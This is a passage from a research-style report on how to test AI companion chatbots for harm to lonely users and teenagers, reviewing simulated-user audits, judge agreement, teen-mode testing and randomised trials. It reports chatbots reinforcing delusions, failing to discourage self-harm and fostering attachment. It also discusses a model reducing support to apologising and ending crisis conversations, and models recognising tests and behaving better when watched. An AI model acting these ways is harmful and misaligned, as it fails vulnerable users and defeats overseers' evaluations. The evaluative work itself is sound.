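The same model can also score differently under different criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna met OpenAI's under-18 standard for emotional reliance in 92.7% of cases. On SAFE-Teen's two criteria for relationships, it failed 13% of the time with the prompt for teenagers and 35% without it. The difficulty of the conversations and the version of the model may account for some of the difference. But SAFE-Teen's standard is also harder to meet, and closer to what a parent would want. OpenAI asks whether a reply breaks its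 policy, while SAFE-Teen also requires the chatbot to help reduce the teenager's dependence.

Experts do not fully agree on these standards. The clinicians who helped with SAFE-Teen struggled to decide how actively a chatbot should look for danger, because its questions might give the teenager new worries. Those who favour restraint would presumably mark chatbots as failing less often for missing indirect signs of suicide risk. For MIRROR-Eval, six experts reviewed the definition of each behaviour. Only four accepted the definition of replacing professional care, the behaviour that increased most in companion apps as the crisis deepened. The researchers revised their criteria afterwards.

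Criteria that only list prohibited behaviour have another weakness. MIRROR-Eval labels a conversation "green" if the judge finds no harmful behaviour, even if the chatbot offers no useful support. A company could earn that label by making its chatbot politely apologise and end every conversation about suicide. The chatbot would avoid exploiting users in the narrow sense, but it would abandon them in a crisis. Any pass mark should therefore also require some protective behaviour, such as a referral that the user can follow.

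### What failures and passes can prove

A single failure proves that a version of the chatbot can behave harmfully towards a user who writes in a certain way. This refutes any claim that the company knows of no failure. It also makes it harder for the company to call similar harm unforeseeable later. If an outside tester has sent the company a transcript in which its chatbot discourages an isolated teenager from seeking help, the company has been warned, and a court may ask how the company responded.

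Failures in these tests are weak evidence of how often chatbots fail real users, because testers look for failures. *CompanionSafe* compared several models for the role of the user and chose the one that drew out the most failures. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a 28% failure rate in such a test does not mean that 28% of lonely users receive unsafe replies. A failure also proves only that the chatbot acted harmfully, not that it succeeded in exploiting someone, because a simulated user has nothing to lose.

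Passing a simulated-user test shows only that the chosen profiles, played by the chosen model, did not bring out a failure that the judge could recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result in SIM-VAIL, with an average score of 1.02 when the same model also played the user and Anthropic models acted as judge. When OpenAI's GPT-5 played the user and judged the conversations, the score rose to 1.9. That was still the lowest in the study, but the near-perfect score had depended on which models ran the test. SIM-VAIL held only 90 conversations with each chatbot, three per profile, and by the rule of three, even a flawless record of that size would not rule out failures that are far from rare. The result also does not extend to kinds of users the test did not simulate, such as a manic 13-year-old.

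A test becomes easier to pass once a company trains its models with it in mind. OpenAI says its simulated users have helped it improve safety. That is a good use for them, but a company that tunes a chatbot against a set of profiles may improve it for those profiles and little else. Mock and colleagues withhold their full scenarios, mainly because some contain dangerous requests or accounts of abuse, which also makes the scenarios harder to train on. A regulator could go further and have an independent tester write new profiles for each release.

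Simulated users are more useful for comparing versions of a chatbot than for certifying one. If a deployer tests last month's version and this month's with the same simulated users, criteria and judge, most of the peculiarities of the test affect both results, and a clear rise in failures is a good reason to delay the release. A deployer that sets the pass mark beforehand, counts failures by conversation as well as by message, and lets someone else choose the user profiles will have fair evidence that the new version behaves no worse in the situations tested. This evidence supports the claim that the deployer took reasonable precautions, but it cannot put an upper limit on harm among real users.

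## Whether test results hold for real users and the live product

A company that tests its chatbot on simulated users assumes that the simulated users write as real ones would, that the judge that grades the conversations recognises harm, that the tested system is the one the public uses, and that the chatbot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true, and a good score is then poor evidence of how the chatbot treats a lonely teenager.

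### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers with the same 165 airline and shopping problems, all talking to the same chatbot. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, success and ratings of the chatbot matched people's. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

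The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once and seldom seemed unsure. When the chatbot made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people were more likely to push back. The chatbot therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people. GPT-5.1, acting as a simulated customer, also overrated the chatbot's overall performance by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models that developers had trained to imitate people scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

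*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes realsim, a framework that compares 1,000 real conversations, each about a single task such as writing a CV, with conversations in which simulated users attempt the same tasks. The comparison covers eight features, including length, emotion and personal disclosure. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, compared with 2,102 for a simulator that used GPT-5.2 and a matching persona. Simulated users also expressed more joy, praised the chatbot more and revealed more about themselves, all of which can make a chatbot look better than it is.

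Both studies concern everyday tasks. Realsim covers mental health, but only conversations with one definite task, which leaves out people who ramble without a clear request. For people in distress, the main evidence comes from SIM-VAIL, the audit with simulated psychiatric patients. Clinicians who reviewed 488 of its exchanges rated their realism 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. This shows that single exchanges look plausible, but as Liu and colleagues point out, judging conversations one at a time can miss problems with the whole set, such as too many articulate patients and too few who type "idk" and leave.

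Simulators that are too cooperative could hide the failures that matter most here. In SAFE-Teen, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when the simulated teenager turned down help from other people. If simulated teenagers accepted such help 80% of the time and real ones only 20%, a test would understate the rate of these failures by about 11 points. Simulators told to provoke failures, like those in SIM-VAIL, may overstate them, so a deployer cannot correct for unrealistic simulated users with a single adjustment.

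### What weak agreement among clinicians means for a pass mark

In SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate how concerning the chatbots' replies were. The automated judge's scores correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41, so the judge's scores matched a clinician's ratings at least as closely as another clinician's did.

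That comparison makes the judge look better than it should, because the clinicians agreed so little with one another. But the figures can also be read more favourably. If each clinician's rating combines a view that clinicians share with independent individual differences, the judge's correlation with the shared view would be 0.49 / √0.41, or about 0.77. Two automated judges from different companies agreed more closely, at 0.91 for whole conversations, but this is weaker evidence because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

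Disagreement among clinicians is the bigger problem for a pass mark. Suppose two clinicians each fail the tenth of replies they rate worst. If their ratings follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.41, the second will fail only about 27% of the replies that the first failed. A company that wanted a good result could look for a clinician who agreed with it, and no one would have to act dishonestly.

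Random disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of replies, so a comparison between two chatbots is more dependable than a verdict on one reply. Consistent strictness does not cancel out. If the rule allows 5% of replies to be concerning, a lenient clinician who finds 3% will pass a chatbot that a strict colleague, who finds 8%, will fail. SIM-VAIL's measure of agreement that also counts such differences in strictness was 0.31. For a panel of k clinicians, the reliability of the average rating is

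k × 0.31 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.31)

A panel needs about nine members to reach 0.8, a level that researchers often treat as good. A regulator could use a panel of that size to set the pass mark and publish how each member would have ruled. It could also define failures as concretely as possible. For example, "did not mention any outside help" leaves less room for disagreement than "concerning".

Six experts reviewed MIRROR-Eval's definitions of behaviour for Liao and colleagues, and on average accepted 95% of them. This shows that the criteria are sensible, but not that the judge, GPT-5.4, applied them correctly, because the experts did not rate transcripts it had scored. The gap between the best and worst products is probably too wide for ordinary judging errors to explain. The exact rates, which a pass mark would depend on, are less certain.

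### Testing the model rather than the product

Most automated tests reach a model through its API, the interface developers use to build the model into their own software. The public uses an app, which may add a system prompt, filters, memory of past chats and a router that sends sensitive messages to a different model.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT with their API versions, which OpenAI's documentation presented as equivalent. A language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For half of the conversations, research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand.

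GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. In the app it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and behaved somewhat worse in the app. An outsider with only API results therefore cannot tell whether the app is better or worse than those results indicate. API tests alone would also have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

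The study was small, with 14 conversations for each model and route, and its two human graders agreed about as weakly as SIM-VAIL's clinicians. Its user was not always believable. In one conversation, the user claimed to be riding in an ambulance and then arriving at hospital while still sending messages, and GPT-5 went along with it. The large differences still held whichever grader's ratings the researchers used.

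Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with August results for the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API had not changed. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a difference in testing method probably doesn't explain the change in GPT-5. An auditor could have failed GPT-5 in August and passed it in October, and a reader could not have told from the model's name which result applied.

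Testing the live product, as Liao and colleagues did, solves the first problem but not the second, because companies update their apps without public version numbers. A deployer could solve both by giving auditors access to a dated log of changes and a copy of the product that includes its memory, filters and router. Any certificate should name a version and lapse when the company changes the model or the system prompt.

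OpenAI runs the disallowed-content tests in its GPT-5.6 system card without the product's added safeguards, to check the model itself. The results may understate how safe the product is, since a filter could catch some of the failures. But the tests also leave out app features that could make it less safe.

### Chatbots that recognise a test

A chatbot that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in tests than with the public. In their work on simulating deployment, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of conversations and asked it whether each was a test or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of standard test as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The standard tests mostly contained coding, exam questions or staged temptations to misbehave, and their format had obvious clues. A test that simulates a teenager texting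 in lower case has fewer such clues.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. In tests for scheming, references to an evaluation appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI's system cards, including the one for GPT-5.6, now cover "metagaming", which is a model's reasoning about how its overseers will judge it.

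In SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign in the transcripts that any chatbot recognised the audit, but a chatbot could have recognised it without saying so. Recognition mainly makes passes less reliable, because a chatbot may behave better when it knows it is being tested. A chatbot that fails even then is unlikely to treat real users better. Testers could measure the risk by mixing their transcripts with real ones, asking the chatbot to pick out the tests, and publishing the result next to the safety score.

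### What testers found in ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and features for accounts known or suspected to belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's testers had already examined ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, and they repeated their prompts after the launch. The assessment, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), draws on more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch. It rates the product an "unacceptable risk" and urges OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

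Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. The testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
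| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% afterwards for prompts about depression, but rose from 4% to 58% for prompts about substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though none of them needed one. The institute's clinicians judged much of the advice itself to be sound.

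The 26% figure depends on what counts as a referral. If the institute had counted encouragement to tell a trusted adult, ChatGPT would have failed at most 6% of the time. The institute has a good reason for the stricter rule, since a teenager whose father hits her may have no adult at home she can safely tell. But the rule is still a judgment call, and the institute did not measure how much its raters agreed.

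The results are better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved in September than of how the teen mode's launch changed it. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, which chance could easily explain. The drop in hotline referrals is larger, but OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot separate the two effects.

OpenAI replied that its own, larger data show an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s over the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings can be true. Displays may rise because more teenagers are in crisis or because ChatGPT shows hotlines to people who do not need them, while it still misses many who do. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish how often ChatGPT gives a referral in conversations that need one.

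The test of parental alerts is harder to interpret. ChatGPT can notify a parent whose account is linked to their child's when it detects a serious risk. On more than a dozen new linked accounts, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. The main crisis tests ran for weeks and produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first disclosure of a crisis, and the two after the launch came within an hour. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

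OpenAI objected that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, but it stands by its conclusion. If six of them had been linked for long enough and none produced an alert, the upper limit on the chance of an alert in such a conversation would be 39%. That would be a poor result for a safety feature, but the institute does not say how many accounts had been linked for long enough.

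The accounts that did produce alerts had a long history of crisis topics and had presumably been linked for a long time, so the evidence cannot show which of the two mattered. Testers could find out by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations. Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, a parent who links the accounts on the evening she becomes worried gets no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI mentioned the delay in its help pages only after the institute had shown it a draft.

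ChatGPT also estimates users' ages, so that teenagers who register as adults still get teen mode. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about homework, puberty and summer camp, and eventually stated that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved any of the accounts to teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals, that an estimate can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in teen mode.

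A seven-day test cannot show that the system would never have moved the accounts, though even two weeks is a long time for a child in crisis to wait. Results from accounts registered to teenagers also do not apply to a 13-year-old who registered as 19. In SAFE-Teen, instructions for users under 18 cut failures substantially, so a child using the chatbot without those instructions may have a considerably less safe product.

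Some of the findings could only have come from the live app, not from API tests. During a conversation with a tester who described hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, ChatGPT asked which of two replies the tester preferred. An hour into another conversation, about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. Asking a person in crisis for data and approval is close to exploitation in the sense used here, even if nobody intended the requests to appear at that moment.

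Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, the company it criticised, and from other technology companies whose services it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute discloses its industry funding in the online version, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), and asserts full editorial independence. Such funding would be more likely to make a verdict too lenient than too harsh. But Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter laws on chatbots, which gives it a reason to emphasise failures. Its published percentages and test conditions are therefore more useful to a regulator than its overall rating.

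### Replaying the conversations of people who came to harm

Tests can avoid unrealistic simulated users by using messages from real ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 passages of up to 20 messages from the chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. For each user message in a passage, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. An automated judge then checked the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion, claiming romantic affection or discouraging self-harm.

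When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short passages and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added. Most of the tests with simulated users stop after 20 turns or fewer, so they may miss some of the worst behaviour. Longer histories are harder to anonymise. Moore and colleagues could not do it reliably, so they keep the histories private, and outsiders cannot repeat the most realistic part of the test.

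The replay also shows why comparing a new model with the original transcripts can mislead. Chatbots had shown delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the original replies, most of which came from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the share was 50.3%. Part of the drop probably comes from selection, because the researchers had chosen passages with harmful replies, much as OpenAI built test sets from older models' mistakes. The replay also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of other conversations. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4's 15.6% with the 50.3% than with the 86.2%. That is still a clear improvement, but newer models were not better on every behaviour or at every company.

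Eighteen people cannot represent everyone whom a chatbot might harm, and the judge agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time. The method also tests one reply at a time. The user's next message is always the one he sent to the original chatbot, so the test cannot show whether a better reply would have calmed him down. Simulated users can react to the new reply, but they may not react as people do. A deployer that used both simulated users and replayed real conversations would have stronger evidence than either method gives alone, especially if the results agreed.

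### Forecasting failure rates before release

DelusionEval replays conversations that went badly. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays ordinary traffic, which lets OpenAI estimate how often failures will occur. OpenAI has begun to use the simulation in its pre-release safety reviews, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Williams and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones, so the simulation also avoided most of the problem of models recognizing tests. But for GPT-5.4,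 the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The method is therefore most useful for warning of large changes.

For vulnerable users, the main weakness of the forecasts is that they combine all users. OpenAI forecast mental health violations in 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns. If 1% of turns came from people in distress and all the violations occurred in those turns, the rate for these people would be 2%. The simulation also leaves out temporary chats and users who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People who are ashamed of what they are writing may be especially likely to choose one of these options.

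A simulation can also miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The simulation cannot show the new model leading a user astray over several weeks either, because the model writes only a single reply to a history that an older model helped to create.

A forecast is useful as evidence because anyone with the later data can check it. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its method in the meantime, but it promised to make such checks a priority. Outsiders can make rougher forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. But people who agreed to have their chats published were probably less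 likely to confide a crisis, so WildChat is a weak substitute for private data on vulnerable users. A deployer could instead run the simulation separately on conversations in which users disclosed a crisis or appeared to be minors, publish the forecast before release, and have an auditor measure the actual rate afterwards with the same method.

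## Randomised studies with real users

Simulated and replayed conversations show what a chatbot writes, but the effect reading of exploitation concerns what happens to users. The most direct way to find that out is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to conditions, such as two versions of a chatbot, so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the conditions. The main trials of chatbots as everyday companions have lasted two to four weeks. None has found that the chatbot made the average participant lonelier, but they included few of the people whom a chatbot is most likely to harm.

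### What random assignment adds

In a trial published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a fellow first-year student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to act like an ideal friend by listening, validating feelings and checking in, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). All the students answered a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

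Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, the news site 404 Media reported. The similar drop in the journal group suggests that the chatbot, Sam, had little to do with its users' improvement. If the researchers had tested only Sam, the 2% might have looked like a small success. But new students make friends as the term goes on, and people who feel unusually low when they sign up for a study tend to recover. Random assignment spreads such influences evenly across the groups, so they largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

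A change measured within a single group lacks this protection. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* reports that perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in its active-use group, but that figure alone cannot show how much of the rise the chatbots caused.

The UBC students who chatted with Sam were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who wrote in a journal, but two weeks later they were no less lonely than the journal group. A company that measured only mood after each chat would have found only the benefit. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards those partners. The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it.

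The trial has some weaknesses as a comparison of people with machines. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the student pairs met briefly in person before texting, which may have built some trust. Most of the students were not severely lonely at the start. With only about 100 people per group, the trial also cannot rule out a modest difference between the chatbot and the journal in either direction.

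The researchers stress that they did not find chatbots harmful, and a chatbot does not exploit people just by being worse company than a classmate. The result would count against a chatbot that replaced the classmate, but this trial could not test whether that happens because it gave each student only one of the tasks.

### Why time spent proves so little

The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to one of nine conditions for four weeks. Each condition combined a way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They measured participants' loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

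In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that participants were less lonely on average after the study, especially those who had used the engaging voice. They also warned that long daily use could reinforce problems such as socialising less. In the latest version, from October 2025, they report no significant effects from the assigned conditions. A deployer that cites this trial as evidence that an engaging voice relieves loneliness is relying on a claim the researchers have since dropped.

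The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused any fall in loneliness over the four weeks. It can only show whether one way of using ChatGPT is better than another. With about 109 people in each of the nine groups, it is also too small to establish that any two conditions are equally safe.

Fang and colleagues did find that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. Critics of chatbots usually cite this finding, but the researchers did not assign people to longer or shorter use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it does not account for events during the study. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also start talking to the chatbot every night.

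If the assigned condition changes how long people chat, adjusting for time spent when comparing conditions can hide a real harm. Suppose an engaging voice keeps people talking for ten extra minutes a day, and every ten minutes a day raises loneliness by one point. The voice then makes people one point lonelier. But among people who chat for equally long, those with the voice and those without it are equally lonely, so the adjusted effect is zero. This is a serious mistake in a study of exploitation, because the extra time both benefits the company and causes the harm.

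The adjustment can also make a useless feature look helpful. Suppose that neither text nor voice affects loneliness, and that half the people in each group have a bad month, which leaves them with a loneliness score of 50 instead of 40. With text, only those having a bad month chat for more than ten minutes a day, while everyone does with the engaging voice. Among people who chat for that long, the average score is 50 with text and 45 with voice. The voice seems to reduce loneliness by five points only because it draws less lonely people into the group of heavy users.

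The main analysis should therefore compare everyone assigned to one condition with everyone assigned to another, however long they chatted. Researchers who want to measure the effect of time spent chatting have to randomise it. A deployer could, for example, limit some users to 30 minutes a day and others to two hours, and later compare how lonely the two groups are and how well they sleep.

### Stronger attachment without better health

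Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship through behaviour such as joking, simulating emotions, claiming human experiences and showing a personal interest in the user.

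The researchers trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers they could add to the model's internal activity to make it more relationship-seeking or subtract to make it less so. They used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 left the model, Llama-3.1-70B, unchanged. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can persuade a chatbot to ignore them. In simulated conversations where users asked for a different style halfway through, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier sessions.

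After each session or week, participants answered questions on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares average answers at the two relationship-seeking strengths with those at the two strengths below zero.

| Measure | Difference with relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
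| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The relationship-seeking models' lead in engagement over the other models shrank from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Yet their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew, and faster with the relationship-seeking models. Some of the increase came in the final week, when the trial and its payments were about to end, but the payments ended for everyone, so losing them cannot easily explain the difference between the models.

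Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between wanting and liking, which also occurs in some addictions. They sorted participants by whether each feeling had risen or fallen, and 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. About a quarter would have done so if both feelings had changed at random, so the 23% doesn't measure how common dependence is. The difference between conditions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The first of these results was barely statistically significant, in a one-sided test for an increase.

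One measure recorded behaviour rather than self-reported feelings. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking models but also common with the coldest one, so the average difference between warm and cold models was not significant.

This attachment brought no measurable benefit to health. The relationship-seeking group scored about the same as the relationship-avoiding group on a combined measure of emotional health, with a 95% interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. On social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, the interval ran from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. If a regulator had set a margin of 0.1 standard deviations beforehand, the relationship-seeking models would have passed on both measures.

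This is fairly good evidence that, over four weeks of brief use, a warmer chatbot does not damage the average adult's health. But that is not enough to rule out exploitation. The relationship-seeking models made people sadder to stop and more eager to return, which a company can turn into revenue, while the only measurable benefit to users was a brief improvement in mood. The trial therefore found a likely gain for the company but no clear loss to the user. A longer trial might show whether users do lose something.

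The topic of conversation mattered more for health. Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11 worse). Personal conversations would narrowly have failed a test with a margin of 0.1, because the interval extends to 0.11. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one session with the chatbot. Compared with them, people who discussed personal matters for a month were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were slightly better off. People who discussed personal matters may therefore have missed a benefit without becoming worse off than before. The comparison with the one-session group is weaker evidence, because the study did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions.

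The effects did not rise steadily with the dose. Attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the chatbot may have seemed uncomfortably human. The researchers scored 100 models, and the typical 2025 release corresponded to a strength of about 0.3, fairly close to the peak. A deployer could exploit this curve by comparing its product with an extremely effusive chatbot that users find off-putting. Comparing it with a deliberately cold one may instead exaggerate the effect of ordinary friendliness.

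The steered Llama model was not a commercial product, so its results concern a feature that many products share rather than any one product. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested a real companion app. It assigned 183 American adults either to talk to Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships.

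Word games are a sensible comparison because they also take up time on a phone and involve words but offer no company. But the trial was so small that, with groups of equal size, a simple comparison of final scores would have a margin of error of almost 0.3 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores would reduce this, but probably not enough to rule out a harm of 0.1 standard deviations.

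Guingrich and Graziano found that people who had a stronger desire for social contact tended to see Replika as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a larger impact on their relationships. This fits the worry that lonely people are more easily affected. However, the researchers measured impact as distance from a neutral answer, so a large benefit and a large harm counted equally. They also could not randomise how much people wanted company or how human Replika seemed to them, so these associations may have other causes.

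### Who is missing from the trials

All of these trials recruited volunteers who were well enough to follow a schedule, and none involved much use of a chatbot.

| Trial | Participants | Use of the chatbot | Approximate total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 5.3 minutes a day on average | 2.5 hours |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults | 5 to 10 minutes on weekdays | 1.8 to 3.5 hours |
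| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | at least 10 minutes a day | at least 3.5 hours |
| UBC | 296 first-year students | 8 to 10 messages a day | 110 to 140 messages |

A teenager who chats for an hour every night exceeds the longest of these minimum totals in four days. Adam's Law, which lets children use a companion chatbot for two hours a day by default, would allow 56 hours in four weeks. Even the heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The trials therefore provide evidence about light use, and would not show a harm that begins only when a chatbot displaces sleep or friends.

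Heavy users are important to study, but a sample that represents the whole population contains few of them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper to the MIT trial, found that very high use went with more self-reported signs of dependence, both in the trial and on the platform. In the UK trial, 4% of participants had been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support before it began. That is about 80 people, or 16 for each of the five strengths. If the highest strength had badly hurt half of those 16, averaging their results with those of the other 380 or so would have concealed the harm.

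Minors are also largely absent from these studies. Kirk and colleagues and Guingrich and Graziano enrolled nobody under 18, and the UBC students were close to adulthood. Applying their results to a 14-year-old assumes that she responds to a chatbot much as an adult does, which is disputed. We also can't assume that every effect is worse for teenagers, since some teenagers may tire of a chatbot's affection sooner than a lonely adult would.

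Trials seldom recruit people in crisis, and participants who fall into one may drop out. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who had at least one session, which is excellent for a month-long online trial, and dropout was similar at every strength. Losing the other 176 people hardly affects an average, but if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 500, the four cases expected in this trial could all be among them.

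The results may also overstate or understate how good the chatbot is for isolated people. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC trial's senior author, suggests that AI companions might be more valuable to them, such as to elderly adults, because students have many other chances to meet people. A widow who sees nobody for days may gain more from a chatbot than a student does, but she may also depend on it more.

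### What ethics allows

Ethics committees generally allow random assignment only where experts are unsure which condition is better (equipoise). They also require informed consent, which a person in a psychotic episode may be unable to give. For minors, a parent usually has to agree as well. This excludes teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents, and they may be among those at greatest risk.

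Safeguards create a different problem by changing what the trial tests. Participants in the UK trial could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, though they used it only for technical problems. They also received educational material every week and, at the end, advice about relationships with AI. Most people who use a companion app at home have no researchers looking after them. If a monitor notices that a participant is in danger and phones her, researchers may record a good outcome that the chatbot alone would not have produced.

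Monitors who step in to protect participants can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Trials can allow for this by counting each intervention against the chatbot. For example, if a monitor steps in because the chatbot encouraged a participant to stop taking medication, the researchers should record a serious failure even if she comes to no harm.

With such monitoring, researchers can run randomised studies of chatbots with vulnerable people, including those who are ill. For example, a team at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot it had built, in a trial that included 106 people with diagnosed depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. The control group waited four weeks before getting access, according to the news site Refractor.

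The Therabot trial provides much less evidence about ordinary chatbots. Therabot's makers designed it to treat patients, while a companion app may earn more when users stay longer. Comparison with a waiting list also shows only whether the chatbot is better than four weeks without it, not whether a particular feature exploits people. Once the waiting group receives access, there is no longer a group without the chatbot for comparison.

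Excluding vulnerable people from trials also raises an ethical problem. A lonely 15-year-old whom a trial turns away can still use the same app, with no one monitoring them or recording the result. Researchers can reduce the risk of including such people by recruiting existing users and randomly moving some of them to a version expected to be safer. No one should then face more risk than before, and those who keep the current version are now monitored. The main objection is that researchers who are confident the new version is safer should give it to everyone. That is right if the evidence is strong, but a company that disputes the evidence has little reason to object to a trial that would test it.

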